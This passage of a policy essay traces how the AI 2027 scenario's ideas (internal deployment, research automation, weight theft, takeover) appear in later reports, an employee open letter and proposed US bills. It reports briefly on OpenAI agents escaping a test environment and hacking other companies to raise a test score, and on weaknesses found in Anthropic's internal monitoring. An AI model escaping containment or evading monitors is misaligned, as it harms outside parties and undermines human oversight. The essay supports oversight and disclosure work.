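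In their report, Stix and colleagues cite *AI 2027* and its timelines supplement, which they consulted on 3 April, the day the scenario was published. They repeat specific details from the scenario, such as algorithmic progress that is 50% faster by early 2026 and AI with the research taste of a 25th-percentile scientist by early 2027. They also thank Kokotajlo among the people who gave feedback or discussed the work with them.

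The publication of *AI 2027* cannot have prompted the report, because nobody could plan and write its two large reviews of law and industry in two weeks. Kokotajlo may have influenced earlier drafts, though the acknowledgments do not record what he contributed. Without the citations, the report would lose some dates and illustrations but keep both of the dangers it describes and all of its recommendations.

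Aschenbrenner does not appear in the reference list, although two passages recall his work. One describes a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, but it cites a 2023 post by Tom Davidson, which came out before "Situational Awareness". The other is a footnote about companies merging with a government project, which calls for rules on internal deployment even in that case. The idea of such a merger could have come from many sources by 2025.

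### What companies should report

The AI Futures Project also commented on policy directly in 2025, in posts including *Early US policy priorities for AGI* and *The world's first frontier AI regulation is surprisingly thoughtful: the EU's Code of Practice*. The second post praised the code after it was finished, which doesn't show that the project influenced it. A draft of the code from March 2025, before *AI 2027* came out, already treated the ability to do AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

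New rules in California, New York and the EU require companies to report something about internal use, but leave open exactly what. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tried to fill this gap. They propose questions about what internal models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has and who is responsible. Four have priority:

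- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor its models for, and how will it respond?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The second question is directly about the gap between internal and public models. Answers to the fourth would show how much people still supervise the research, which OpenBrain's researchers gradually become unable to do. The full list also includes a question about how many employees can use the models, the answer to which would reveal an "elite silo", but it is not among the four.

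Charnock and colleagues cite Stix and colleagues repeatedly, but they cite neither scenario in their main text. Any influence from *AI 2027* is therefore probably second-hand, and they do not repeat the dates and speed-ups that Stix and colleagues took from it. They also reject Stix and colleagues' definition of internal deployment, which covers only models used "exclusively" inside a company. Under that definition, a model no longer counts once customers get access, even if the company is still using it to train its successor. Charnock and colleagues instead define an internally deployed model by what it is used for, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's systems, whether or not the public can use it too. This is a clear improvement because a company can no longer end its duty to report by releasing the model.

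Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. That is probably often enough while AI speeds up research only a little, but in *AI 2027* about seven years of ordinary progress happen in the three months to the end of September. Timely reporting would then depend almost entirely on the rule for significant changes. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet defined such a change precisely and that companies would have to monitor themselves.

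Companies might also mislead in their reports, and outsiders cannot easily check a report about a model they have never used. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That is optimistic for a company that expects to win a decisive race within months. Outside inspection is more reassuring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report, and a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses.

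Companies have also begun to test models before using them internally. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to look for signs of misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview before most of its staff could use it. METR had asked for such tests 15 months before the model was announced, and Stix and colleagues a year before. It is unknown whether either request persuaded Anthropic, and concern about its own model would have been reason enough to test it.

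### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 when Willison (2026) described it on 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

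More than 1,200 AI workers wrote that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown.

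The letter describes the same feedback loop as both scenarios, and many of the signatories had probably heard of *AI 2027*, whose team had given a talk at OpenAI. But the signatories had better evidence because they could see how much of their own work AI was doing, so they did not need either scenario to think that automated research might be close.

Recent events could instead explain the letter's timing. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said the industry might have to pace AI development so society could prepare for new abilities.

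The breach explains the letter's timing better than its content. The letter is about automated AI research, but the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The people who wrote it were probably already worried about automated research, and the breach made it easier to collect signatures. We could credit *AI 2027* with more than helping to make the idea familiar only if a signatory said that the scenario had changed their mind.

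The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, replied to the letter with a list of measures that officials could put in a bill, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Fist, Khan and colleagues accepted that there was evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but were less sure how much it would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They were not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they looked for measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never appeared.

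If pacing became necessary, Fist and colleagues would first set thresholds for dangerous levels of automation. Once a company passed one, the government would encourage it to move researchers and computing power from the riskiest work to safety research or to getting existing AI into wider use. Their plan resembles Kokotajlo's proposal to reserve 80% of computing power for customers, but would apply only after a company crossed a threshold. It also avoids the government AI project that Aschenbrenner predicted and that a congressional commission had compared to the Manhattan Project.

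They want to extend America's lead over China to gain time to manage risks, and Aschenbrenner wanted a lead for much the same reason. They also want American intelligence agencies to help companies resist spies, including AI agents. These two ideas resemble "Situational Awareness" more closely than anything else in these proposals, but both were common in Washington by 2026. They also write about giving officials "situational awareness", in the ordinary sense of the term.

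Fist and colleagues point to three federal bills that would cover internal models. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports on the risks of internal use, and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to *AI 2027*, because it would require reports on an internal model that has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research.

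However, that last duty applies only if the model shows the ability "when unprompted". OpenBrain tells Agent-2 to do research, so its lawyers could argue that the model was never unprompted and the company had nothing to report. If the bill is meant to cover ordinary automated research, it should omit those two words.

### What the documents kept and left out

In the table below, "adopted" means an idea appears at roughly full strength, whatever its source. METR's column shows which ideas were available before *AI 2027*.

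| Element of the scenarios | METR, January 2025 | Stix and colleagues, April 2025 | Charnock and colleagues, 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Fist and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-public gap | Present | Adopted | Adopted | Not in its request | Adopted |
| Research automation as a danger threshold | Mentioned as a reason for strong security | Adopted | Softened: a reason to report | Adopted, without a threshold | Adopted |
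| Theft of weights | Present | Softened: strong security, but theft is outside the main scope | Softened: one risk among several | Not in its request | Adopted |
| Whistleblowers | Present | Adopted | Softened: one item in a list | Not in its request | Adopted, in law |
| Small-group control | Present | Adopted, including coups | Softened: who has access | Not in its request | Softened: regulation should not concentrate power |
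| Explosive speed | Absent | Adopted, with a milder example | Softened: mentioned as a risk | Softened: "hard to predict" | Softened: uncertain |
| AI takeover | Sabotage and escape only | Softened: control of a company, then attacks on infrastructure | Softened: sabotage of research | Softened: loss of control | Softened: "serious and irreversible harms" |

The gap between internal and public AI systems and whistleblower protection carried over best into the five policy documents, while the speed and ending of *AI 2027* carried over least. None of the five describes AI killing nearly everyone. The documents rarely explain why they left something out, so the reasons below are inferences.

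A proposal gains supporters when it depends on fewer predictions. Someone who expects automated researchers in 2040 can still support a whistleblower law today, but would probably reject one justified by a predicted catastrophe in 2030. Fist and colleagues come close to saying this when they ask for measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research never became dangerous.

The intended readers probably mattered as well. Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies, which are unlikely to adopt rules that treat their executives as future dictators. They describe a coup, but the safeguards they propose look like ordinary corporate controls. Employees and executives who sign a public letter have even less reason to bring up secrecy or abuse of power by their own employers. They can blame competition instead, which lets every company agree without admitting fault.

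Lawmakers also need to base rules on events that someone can observe. An inspector can check whether a company filed a report or tested a model before using it, but not whether the model secretly seeks power. Lawmakers can therefore use the parts of *AI 2027* about who knows what and when more easily than the parts about the AI's motives.

Leaving out the speed is a problem, though, because quarterly reports and monthly board meetings work best when little changes in between. Thresholds are a reasonable compromise, because people who disagree about the pace can still agree in advance on what to do if research accelerates. But the thresholds would need a measure of acceleration that does not come from the companies they would restrain.
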